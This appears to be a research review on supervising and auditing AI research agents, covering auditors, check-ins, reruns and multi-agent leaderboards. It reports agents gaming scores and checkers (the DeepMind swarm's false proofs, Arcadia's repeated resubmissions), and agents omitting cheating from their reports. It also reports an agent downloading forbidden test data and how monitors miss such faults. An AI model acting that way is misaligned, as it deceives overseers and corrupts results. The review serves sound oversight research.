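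*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends organising logs into a database. For an audit, each row can be one attempt, with its time, code version, data, seed, score and final status. The paper's worked example drops incomplete runs, which makes sense for measuring what a model can do. An auditor looking for selective reporting should keep them, because the agent's report is most likely to omit abandoned attempts.

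The next step is to compare the report with counts that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the wheat report mentions 40 variants, but the computer's records list 58 training runs. If ten of the other 18 were repeats with new seeds, the agent still has eight to explain.

A person should read some of the log directly. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with successes that took suspiciously few steps, scores just above a threshold, and tasks whose scores vary widely between attempts. Reading roughly five steps on either side of a critical moment can be more helpful than reading a whole transcript. In the wheat project, one such moment was when the agent widened the crop. Keyword searches are a poor substitute for reading. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

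The way a system organises its records also affects what an automated auditor finds. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from each of three research systems, altered 25 of them to make the results look better, and had GPT-5.6 Sol look for the altered ones. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect auditor scores 1. The auditor scored 0.965 when it had the records of their own system, which saves a linked checkpoint at every step, and 0.268 when it had only the report.

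The auditor did worse on the other two systems' records, even when the evidence was there. One report had been altered to remove a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Queen and colleagues built the system that came out best. They also altered half the claims, so a supervisor can't infer from the 0.965 figure how reliable an alarm would be where errors are rare. The auditor also had to find claims that contradicted the record, which is easier than finding a flaw in the research itself.

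### Testing the code against the claims

With the history in place, the auditor can find the code behind each claim in the report. Mismatches are common even in systems designed to prevent them. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited their own research system and found that 3.6% to 16.7% of accepted claims disagreed with their sources, code or experiments, depending on the task and the kind of mismatch. Three other systems did worse in every comparison.

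A program can check whether the numbers in different files agree, while a model can sometimes work out whether those numbers are right. Dong tested both on the 74 correct results, each of which came with a short program, a log, a results file and a report. Dong also made a faulty copy of each result and its files. In 49 copies, the files disagreed. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all contained the same wrong number, off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000.

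The program that traced reported numbers to their sources caught all 49 inconsistent copies but none of the 25 consistent ones. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by calculating the answer from the code, though two of its calculations were wrong. It could do this because the audited programs were small. Nobody can predict the accuracy of a classifier trained on 8,000 photographs by reading its code, so the supervisor in the wheat project would have to run the code.

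Running the program can also miss faults. In Dong's test it missed four in results close to zero, because the comparison allowed a small absolute difference, and even a large relative error in such small results fell within that limit. A supervisor should set the allowed difference to suit each number.

Models are also poor at finding faults that show up only when many rows are compared. When Dong planted errors in data tables, the model auditor missed all 20 tables that had duplicated rows. A supervisor should therefore use a program that compares images to look for near-identical leaf photographs on both sides of a data split.

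Human reviewers can work with an automated auditor instead of only reading its verdict. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an AI agent that could answer questions about them, and found an average of 3.50 each. Some of the errors may have misrepresented the logs, which the first group didn't have, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the agent and how much from access to the records.

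Of the second group's 33 findings, 19 matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real faults, but the findings still needed checking. The reviewers could also correct the agent. When it reported a statistical inconsistency, one reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the numbers, and the agent withdrew the objection.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Someone who already has an impression of a run tends to look for confirmation in the log. Three case studies that Arcadia Impact published in 2026 show how misleading that impression can be. In each run, a team of four to six Claude agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours, and made a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents could read one another's work. A server scored each submission on data the agents couldn't see and posted the score to a leaderboard.

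In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as "red, dog, triangle", so that it could complete a bundle when given part of it. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

Check-ins, questions put to a copy of an agent's conversation mid-run, revealed three exceptions. One agent abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another dismissed the public practice score as uninformative and optimised the leaderboard score directly. A third decided that the differences near the top were mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, because the final ranking used each agent's best score. Arcadia's researchers concluded that this had not lowered the overall quality of the run, but the researcher in charge had missed it and might also have missed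 more damaging gaming.

In the second run, the agents soon reached the maximum score and built harder tests for themselves. Their task was to train a model to respond to a hidden trigger in a way that would survive further training and not harm the model's general abilities. The agents improved their methods using the harder tests and reached a correct and useful result. Arcadia's researchers think the agents could serve the purpose of the task because they could no longer pursue a higher score. That is plausible, but a single task is weak evidence for it.

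Confirming that this work was sound still took effort, because the agents' descriptions became harder to understand as the run went on. One late title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0".

The third run was the blog-post task, in which the agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions by talking to it. The judges could give the same text 5.75 on one occasion and 3.0 on another, and the agents kept resubmitting their post in the hope of a lucky score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

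The researchers tried three times to correct this. When they asked for new ideas, the agents made a slightly larger edit. When they changed the scoring weights, the agents worked out that half the score now came from a model that debated the post, and ran their own debates to study it. When the researchers supplied a version written by a person, the agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and dropped it. After each correction, the agents went back to resubmitting, still under the instruction to maximise the score.

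Arcadia's researchers repeated the second and third runs with some changes, and the agents behaved in much the same way. The repeat of the third used a different Claude model and lasted 16 hours instead of 6, with no attempts at correction. The similar behaviour suggests the task and the scoring caused most of it. A supervisor who finds such a pattern should therefore change the set-up before running the task again. In this case, that would mean using a less noisy judge and perhaps asking a more open question, since the researchers suspect that prescribing the conclusion encouraged the gaming.

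The researcher was also wrong to dismiss the repeat of the third run as worthless. Check-ins showed that one agent, after restarting with an empty conversation, had stopped resubmitting and collected data from an online forum for alignment research. It returned to chasing the score when it lost first place.

### Questioning the agent

Arcadia's check-in has the agent describe its current goal in its own words and say whether it would behave differently without other agents, a leaderboard or a single winner. A judge model then rates the agent's stated goal and conduct on a scale from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome). A sudden drop in this score shows the supervisor which part of the log to read.

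The agent's answers can also expose a flaw in the set-up. The agent with the near-identical submissions said it would have stopped much earlier without the competition, and was sampling because only its best result counted.

A reader of the case studies objected that a model's answer to a direct question is the weakest evidence available, because it depends partly on what the model predicts the questioner wants to hear. The second question is also a strong hint. The submissions record what the agents did.

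This is a good reason to discount a denial. An admission is more useful because it usually points to something the supervisor can look up, such as ten similar submissions in a row. The hint can distort the answer, but it doesn't affect the run because the question goes to a copy. A supervisor could measure the distortion by asking some copies only the first question. The case studies don't estimate how much gaming the check-ins miss, so a high rating provides little reassurance.

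Studies of cheating on programming tasks also suggest that agents' accounts are informative but unreliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found that nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing, but models varied widely in what they then told the user. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks with a faulty test that conflicted with the instructions. Agents left the conflict out of about 49% of final reports when they had cheated, nearly three times the rate when they had not (about 17%).

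It helps to ask the agent questions whose answers the supervisor can check. For example, the supervisor can ask which attempts the agent left out of the report and where their files are, then compare the answer with the history. Asking whether the agent did anything improper is less useful because it can simply answer no.

### Rerunning what matters

The supervisor should rerun the headline results, along with any claim that earlier steps flagged but couldn't resolve. A second agent can do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks, such as recovering a particular coefficient, using the data and code behind 54 published papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced 78.0% of the papers in full. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks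 right and reproduced 35.8% of the papers in full, partly because it often couldn't get old code to run.

Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the benchmark contains only results that came out identical when people ran the code three times, so the failures are due to the agents rather than the papers. If Claude Code's rate carried over to other work, about 22% of perfectly reproducible papers would show at least one mismatch. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check whether the original run or the agent's run went wrong.

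The opposite error, confirming a result that can't be reproduced, is more dangerous. The ten impossible tasks lacked the necessary data or code, and both agents recognised every time that they couldn't be done. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published paper to the files, Claude Code recognised this only 63% of the time and Codex 90%. In the other cases, the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper.

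In another test, the agents again had the paper, and the instructions asked for "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and for the results closest to the published ones. They recognised the impossible tasks 70% and 60% of the time. Access to the paper is enough to explain Claude Code's decline, while the wording of the instructions seems to have made Codex do worse. All these percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks.

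A second agent should therefore get the data and code without the report or any saved results, and the supervisor should compare the numbers afterwards. The supervisor should also check the log of the rerun, because Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that reproduced figures by reading text files instead of running the scripts. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) judges each result from the files that the rerun produced and does not accept the agent's final message as sufficient evidence.

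Whether to supply the original code depends on what the rerun is meant to test. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two agents reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 study with different amounts of information. They reached the same substantive conclusions from the methods section alone, but generally needed the original code to match the exact numbers. Rerunning the code tests whether it produced the reported numbers, while rebuilding the work from the description tests whether the description is complete and whether the finding depends on a detail that the report left out.

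Another reader of the Arcadia case studies proposed building the second kind of test into the run. The research agent would submit only instructions, a separate agent would implement them, and the score would be based on that implementation. Instructions clear enough for the separate agent should also be easier for a person to follow.

### Deciding what to accept

Kirgis and colleagues point out that an audit's burden of proof depends on its purpose. If one confirmed case would invalidate a result, as training on test data would, the auditor should be set to miss as few cases as possible, and people can check what it flags by hand. If the supervisor wants to know how often agents do something, false alarms matter as much as missed cases, because they inflate the count.

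The supervisor should recompute the affected result after correcting each confirmed fault. If the wheat classifier still shows a gain after the agent removes near-identical photographs from the test data, only the reported number needs to change. If the gain holds for laboratory photographs but not for farm photographs, the report should limit its conclusion to laboratory photographs. A headline result that nobody can trace or rerun should count as unsupported, even if nobody has shown it to be false.

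A supervisor can sometimes save part of a run. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data against instructions while working on predicting the effects of protein mutations, and identified the round in which this happened. Queen and colleagues restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and ran the research again from round 6. Audits of the later rounds found no further access to the test data. Deleting the affected score would not have been enough, because DiscoveryAgent could have used what it learned from the test data in every later round.

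## Supervising groups of agents that share results

The leaked test data in DiscoveryAgent's run could affect only that run. When agents share a leaderboard, a forum or a library of solutions, one agent's fault can enter the work of every agent that reads its results. Suppose the plant-disease laboratory gives the wheat task to ten agents with a shared leaderboard. One agent widens the image crop, its accuracy jumps to 95%, and the other nine adopt the wide crop. No agent has broken a rule, but all ten reports depend on the blue tray, and the supervisor may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

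### When sharing helps

Good methods spread in the same way. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared independent agents with teams that shared a workspace. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the player has to work out. Teams of five completed 8.0% of the games, while the best of five independent agents completed 2.2%. Matching the teams took 33 independent agents and about five times as much generated text. The teams' successes all came from four games. Teams completed one of these in 65% of trials, though none of 64 independent agents had ever completed it.

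Sharing results did not always help. Independent agents did better when computing time was short. On a set of programming tasks where agents couldn't reliably rank partial solutions, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues conclude that, to benefit from sharing, agents need enough computing time and a dependable way to tell whether a teammate's result is an improvement. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), which compares ways for agents to communicate while searching for scientific laws, leaves open whether exchanging partial results helps.

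Checks help agents recognise good methods, but a shortcut that exploits a fault in a check can also look like a good method. Agents that share results then spread the shortcut to each other.

### The DeepMind swarm

In September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, not cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to prove 71 mathematical statements, and a program checked each proof. They could communicate through a public board and direct messages, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. The agents' instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checker.

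In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems with valid proofs. Then one agent found a fault in the checker, and within 27 minutes the group had invalid proofs accepted for the other 34. The rate of accepted proofs roughly doubled, from about 0.65 to 1.26 a minute, although the remaining problems were presumably harder. A supervisor could set an alarm for such a jump without knowing about the fault.

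Of the 100 agents, 9 exploited the fault readily, 5 exploited it after hesitating, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. The 14% cheating rate understates both the damage and the agents' willingness to cheat. Of the 71 results, 34 (48%) were false, and of the 38 agents that noticed the fault, 14 (37%) cheated.

The set-up rewarded cheating. Each problem closed permanently once a submission was accepted, so an agent that needed another half hour for a genuine proof would have found its problem gone. False proofs entered the library as examples for everyone to study. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, some hesitant agents started cheating because they saw false proofs pass and concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff, while others did so after repeatedly losing problems to cheats. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, a study of human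 players, suggests that races to be first can also harm human research.

The agents that objected warned other agents, proposed repairs and filed complaints, and some stopped work in protest. But nobody read the complaints during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

### Controlled experiments on copying

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads, covering about 20,000 agent sessions, four-fifths of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 94% of agents cheated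 after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. In these live teams, agents were not randomly assigned to see one. Cheats would have appeared more often on problems that were easy to cheat on, and the next agent faced the same problem. Vaid got a cleaner estimate by planting cheats in an experiment, where one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

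The starting rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence in the instructions. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. Supervisors should therefore be careful about describing a passing score as acceptance.

Other planted records show what slows the spread:

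| Change to what GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A teammate's warning in the chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| A second warning, in another experiment | 15% | 3% |

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

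Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The gap between 44% and 2% evidently depends on the problem as well as on having a cheating neighbour.

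The DeepMind run shows that the whole sequence can occur without anyone planting a cheat. It can't show which feature of the set-up mattered most, because all the agents had the same library, first-submission rule and unread inbox. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but this doesn't show how often it would happen with other tasks or models.

Vaid's experiments can isolate a cause because they change one thing at a time. Their percentages don't carry over to ordinary research, where honest work can usually succeed. Still, both sources suggest that it matters whether bad results are accepted. Some DeepMind agents took accepted false proofs as a sign that nobody enforced the rule, and in Vaid's experiments agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted.

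### Why hard problems carry more risk

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a simple condition for a shortcut to spread. Suppose each agent reads k accepted solutions before writing its own, and a small share x of all accepted solutions are shortcuts. The chance of reading one is about kx. If an agent that reads one shortcut copies it with probability θ, each attempt produces a new shortcut with probability of about kxθ. It produces a genuine solution with probability u. The share of shortcuts in the next round is therefore about R times x, where

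R = kθ ÷ u

Shortcuts spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below. With five solutions to read, a 6% chance of copying and a 60% success rate, R is 0.5. On harder problems, where honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, R is 3. The formula holds only while shortcuts are rare and no agent starts one independently, but it explains why a group can behave well until only hard problems remain.

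Hu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They trained small models until the models took shortcuts, then gave the models' programs to other agents as examples. When they passed the work along a chain of agents, genuine solutions generally diluted the shortcuts across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, shortcuts persisted in several chains and became more common in one chain of agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model used in the DeepMind swarm.

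How often an agent copies shortcuts depends on its model, in ways that are hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of shortcut in 52% to 85% of its programs, while GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it adopted shortcuts in up to 30% of cases. A supervisor who tests a model alone, or only on its first attempt, may miss the problem.

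### Design choices and their costs

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) propose running large groups of agents under explicit institutions borrowed from human science. A person announces a research call with a budget, and lead agents decide whether to submit a proposal. Three AI judges independently score each proposal on method, value and boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time before the work begins. Agents therefore compete on plans instead of racing to submit the first result. Sceptics, which are agents that test other agents' findings, can win the same grants for replications and never exchange messages with the agents they check.

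In an early trial, one laboratory of agents reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computation. Other laboratories tested the underlying claim and did not all agree, so the person in charge opened another call to settle it. A leaderboard might have shown the 30% saving without the disagreement. However, Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with an unorganised group given the same computing time, so the case for the whole design rests mainly on argument, though its parts can be considered separately.

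In Asaria and colleagues' design, agents read one another's results at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. This delay loses some of the speed that Park and colleagues found when agents shared discoveries during a run. It also only postpones the spread of a false result unless someone checks the result in the meantime.

**Verification before publication.** A result shouldn't enter the library just because it passes the program that agents are trying to satisfy. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In the wheat project, the evaluator could test every large gain on farm photographs before the other agents see the result.

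Checks need to be updated as agents find flaws in them. On EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents share solutions to open mathematical problems, agents had set 11 new records by May 2026. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that they repeatedly had to strengthen the checking programs, in one case by raising the precision to 80 digits. Stricter checks can also reject good work. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the AI reviewers that let through almost no shortcuts also rejected some genuine solutions.

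Rejected cheats may still lead other agents to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Some might have done so anyway, since agents also cheated when the record was empty. Keeping the code of rejected cheats out of the shared record seems sensible, though Vaid did not test whether this stops cheating from spreading.

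Agents don't reliably report their negative results. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) let 40 agents choose which findings to report to others. When told to maximise the team's performance, agents running Qwen3.5-9B disclosed 50% of their positive findings and 36% of their negative ones, while those running GPT-6 Luna disclosed 84% of each. The instructions allowed agents to withhold results, so these rates may be lower than usual.

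The simplest remedy is to have the system post every outcome automatically. Credit can then encourage agents to run the checks, as it did in the laboratory that valued negative results as much as positive ones in the society of 936 agents. Replications use computing time that could go to new ideas, and agents can write proposals with almost no effort. One small call for proposals in Asaria and colleagues' trial drew nearly a hundred, so a supervisor may need to cap the number.

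**A monitored complaints channel.** The DeepMind agents produced plenty of warnings, but an inbox that someone reads once a day would have been too slow for a 27-minute failure. If a complaint includes a test that the system can run, the system could automatically freeze the disputed result and keep its problem open until a person decides. This also gets the warning out before acceptance, when Vaid found it most effective. Mistaken or self-interested complaints can hold up good work, so complaints should include a test.

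**Different models as reviewers.** Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a project the same name. Reviewers that run the same model as the research agents may therefore miss the same faults. But Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat while running the same model as the agents it checked. A different model is probably most useful for finding faults that nobody has told the reviewer to look for, such as the blue tray, though neither study tested this.

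Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the shared facts favoured the wrong option and only individual members knew the decisive facts. With most of the models tested, the groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. They also shouldn't see the automatic score, because most of Hu and colleagues' reviewers accepted more shortcuts when they knew that a program had passed.

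Finally, the supervisor needs a record of which shared results each agent has read. If a result turns out to be false, the supervisor can then identify the affected agents and restart them from an earlier checkpoint. Records of official channels may not include everything an agent reads. In Asaria and colleagues' trial, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computing system, treated it as its own earlier work and cited its results.

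Restarting an agent with an empty conversation may also help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on their next problem after seeing an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

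## How people divide their attention when supervising research agents

Audits, complaints and reruns help only if somebody has time to act on them. A team of agents can produce 200 submissions in under three days. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 33 hours, most of a working week.

In five hours, the supervisor can read 30. If each submission has a 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that a random 30 include at least one faulty submission is

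1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Checking a sample of 30 submissions is a reasonable way to learn that something is wrong, but it will usually miss most of the faults, because the sample will contain on average only 1.5 of the ten or so faulty submissions. Even if all 30 are sound, the true fault rate could still be nearly 10%.

Reading the top-ranked submissions finds more of the faults that matter than reading a random sample. The supervisor will probably use only the best few methods, and a fault that inflates the score moves a submission up the ranking. Suppose ten of 200 submissions are faulty and four of those rank in the top ten. A supervisor who reads the top ten will see all four in under two hours, while ten random submissions would contain half a faulty one on average. However, the supervisor won't learn how common faults are from the top ten, and will miss any good method that scored badly because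 of a bug.

Results that surprised the agent are also worth reading, since a surprise can come from a bug, a shortcut or a discovery. The agent shouldn't pick these results itself, but if it has to predict each score before running the experiment, a program can list the submissions with the largest gaps between prediction and result. In the wheat project, the jump from 86% to 95% would probably come first on both lists. The supervisor still needs a random sample, because an error that produces an unremarkable, expected score appears on neither list.

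A supervisor could spend the five hours checking ten top results, ten surprises and ten random submissions. Ten random submissions have only a 40% chance of including a fault, but combining the samples from three similar runs brings the chance back to 79%.

### What a reader notices

These figures are for a reader who recognises every fault. A reader who notices only half of them has a 53% chance of finding at least one among 30 random submissions.

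A supervisor with ten minutes to check a research agent's log may be able to read only a small part of it. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected 169 logs in which a research agent took a shortcut, including 128 they created by inserting a shortcut into a real log. The median log has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the shortcut. Reading a million characters of ordinary prose takes roughly 12 hours, so a person could read between 1% and 2% of such a log in ten minutes. A model can suggest where to look, but the best of the eight they tested, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of only 0.65 at identifying the exact commands that belonged to the shortcut.

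People also overestimate how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents and checked the agents' work, but often in ways that could not have revealed the hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in long displays of an agent's steps. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

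Before reading an agent's report, a supervisor should decide what evidence would expose a fault, such as a test on farm photographs, and then get that evidence. Planting faults can show how much a supervisor misses, as it can for a monitor.

### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh of how scientists oversee agents. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory work. The field notes they cite date from October to December 2025. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents, but don't say how many. The study describes cases in detail but doesn't estimate how often each problem occurs.

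Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing its work, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervening depends on the other three, because a pause button only helps someone who can tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders had concentrated on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

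One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the benchmark marked the answer as correct. The team discovered the substitution only when it reviewed the agent's procedure afterwards.

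Such reviews can be long even for simple tasks. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. In the fly example, running the agent's program on a second group of flies might have exposed the error with much less reading.

Passi and Singh recommend showing people who supervise an agent live a few signs that matter to the method, instead of everything the agent does. Their example is a graph of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right legs should alternate, so a researcher can see at a glance whether the agent is plotting the wrong data.

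A subtler error can leave the same graph looking plausible. Python counts from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. A supervisor could catch this by running the program on an artificial recording in which the leg lifts at a known frame. The example is weak evidence about live monitoring, though, because the team examined outputs and logs after each run rather than watching the agents continuously.

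**Steering** means instructing and restricting the agent before it starts. The laboratory debated how much of the method to include in the prompt. A sparse prompt leaves the agent to guess, but a detailed one could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to test the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but generated more text, at a higher cost.

Most supervisors want a correct result and aren't testing the agent, so telling it which method to use does no harm. In a study of flies' speeds, for example, a supervisor can tell the agent in one sentence to average each fly's speed first. But it is hard to know in advance which instructions the agent will need.

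### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Passi and Singh conclude that assigning someone to approve or stop an agent's work isn't enough. That person may lack the time, information or authority to do the job, yet still take the blame when something goes wrong. They want builders to let users click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. They also want organisations to decide who can halt an agent or demand a rerun, and to give reviewers time and training.

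The user studies support the diagnosis, since people who were actively checking still missed faults. The fly example supports it less clearly, because people found the error once they looked at the procedure. That example is better evidence that checking the answer alone is not enough.

There is less evidence for the remedies. Passi and Singh did not compare organisations that had adopted them with others that hadn't, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that raised confidence but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. However, reviewers who had DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and an agent to question found far more planted errors than reviewers with only the paper and code. These results may differ because better access helps more when it gives reviewers new evidence than when it rearranges what they already have.

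### When to involve a person

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of different kinds of human involvement. Their system turns an idea into a paper in 23 stages. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven arrangements and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. They report acceptance as a share of valid papers, but the last column below uses all ten topics, because a topic without a valid paper is also a failure.

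| When human input came | Inputs per run | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Accepted papers from ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints (literature, design, final quality) | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six important decisions, early and late | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| The end of every phase | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
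| Only before the experiments | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Early and late advice fixed different problems. On one topic, early advice cut an unworkable plan from 240 experimental conditions to 60. Late advice made the conclusions match the measurements but could not supply evidence the experiments had not produced.

On another topic, the system working alone compared eight methods and got identical results for all eight. Its check for invented numbers passed the paper because the numbers were real. When people gave input at the six decisions, their advice included checking whether the methods gave different results, and the final paper reported real differences.

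The results are less decisive than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that targeted input consistently beats both full autonomy and approval at every stage. With one run per topic, the difference between seven accepted papers and five could easily be luck. It is also puzzling that approval at every stage did worse, since it covered all the stages and each arrangement received the same advice at the stages it covered. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise. They also note that one unlucky step can decide how a run turns out, which could explain part of the gap. The number of inputs is uncertain too, since their text gives 19 for the targeted arrangement and 29 for approval at every stage.

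Another limitation, noted in *Agon* (2026), is that the human input was scripted expert advice inserted at preset stages. The experiment therefore measures the value of good advice, but not whether a busy person would have noticed the problem and given that advice.

*PaperClaw* (2026) found a smaller benefit from feedback throughout a run. Papers written with and without this feedback both scored 7.0, though they were on different topics. An autonomous run that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0, which suggests that people help most when a run is failing.

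Li and colleagues found a similar benefit when an agent built benchmarks for other research agents. A good benchmark is difficult but fair, so lower scores are better as long as AI judges find no fault in the tasks. One benchmark tested whether authors' replies to reviewers resolved the criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a person's one-sentence goal, and 65.9 on the version it built after a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material. On a second benchmark, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

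On a third benchmark, progress stalled after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two copies and gave one of them three instructions about how to build the tasks. The agent's own model scored 64.2 on the benchmark from the instructed copy and 88.1 on the one from the unaided copy.

These are single runs, and the detailed specification always came with selected sources, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Human-written ideas brought no measurable gain in the ten-failures study, but people in that study had already chosen the goal and how to score it. Detailed direction probably mattered more for Li and colleagues' agent because it had to work out what to measure and how.

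These results suggest that each form of involvement has different strengths and limits. Approval at fixed checkpoints can stop a bad design before it uses computing time, but misses problems that arise between checkpoints. Feedback at any stage can rescue a stalled run, but only if someone notices that it has stalled. Review only at the end avoids interruptions and can correct exaggerated claims, but by then a flawed experiment has used its whole budget.

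### The cost of asking too often

*SciΠvot* (2026) points out that more input per run leaves time for fewer runs. Suppose each input takes half an hour. In a 40-hour week, a supervisor could guide 13 runs with six inputs each and, at Liu and colleagues' rates, get about nine accepted papers. With three checkpoints per run, the supervisor could guide 26 runs and get about 13 accepted papers. The other 13 runs would fail, but some of them would still produce finished papers, which someone would have to recognise as bad. The choice therefore depends on how easily the supervisor can tell good papers from bad ones.

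*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more of an agent's actions can make oversight less safe, because each request uses up their attention and makes them more likely to approve automatically. Suppose a supervisor has ten hours to check 200 submissions, ten of which are faulty. If the supervisor spends three minutes on each, they might catch 20% of the faulty ones, or two. If a monitor first picks out 30 submissions that include six of the faulty ones, the supervisor can spend 20 minutes on each and might catch 80% of those six, or about five.

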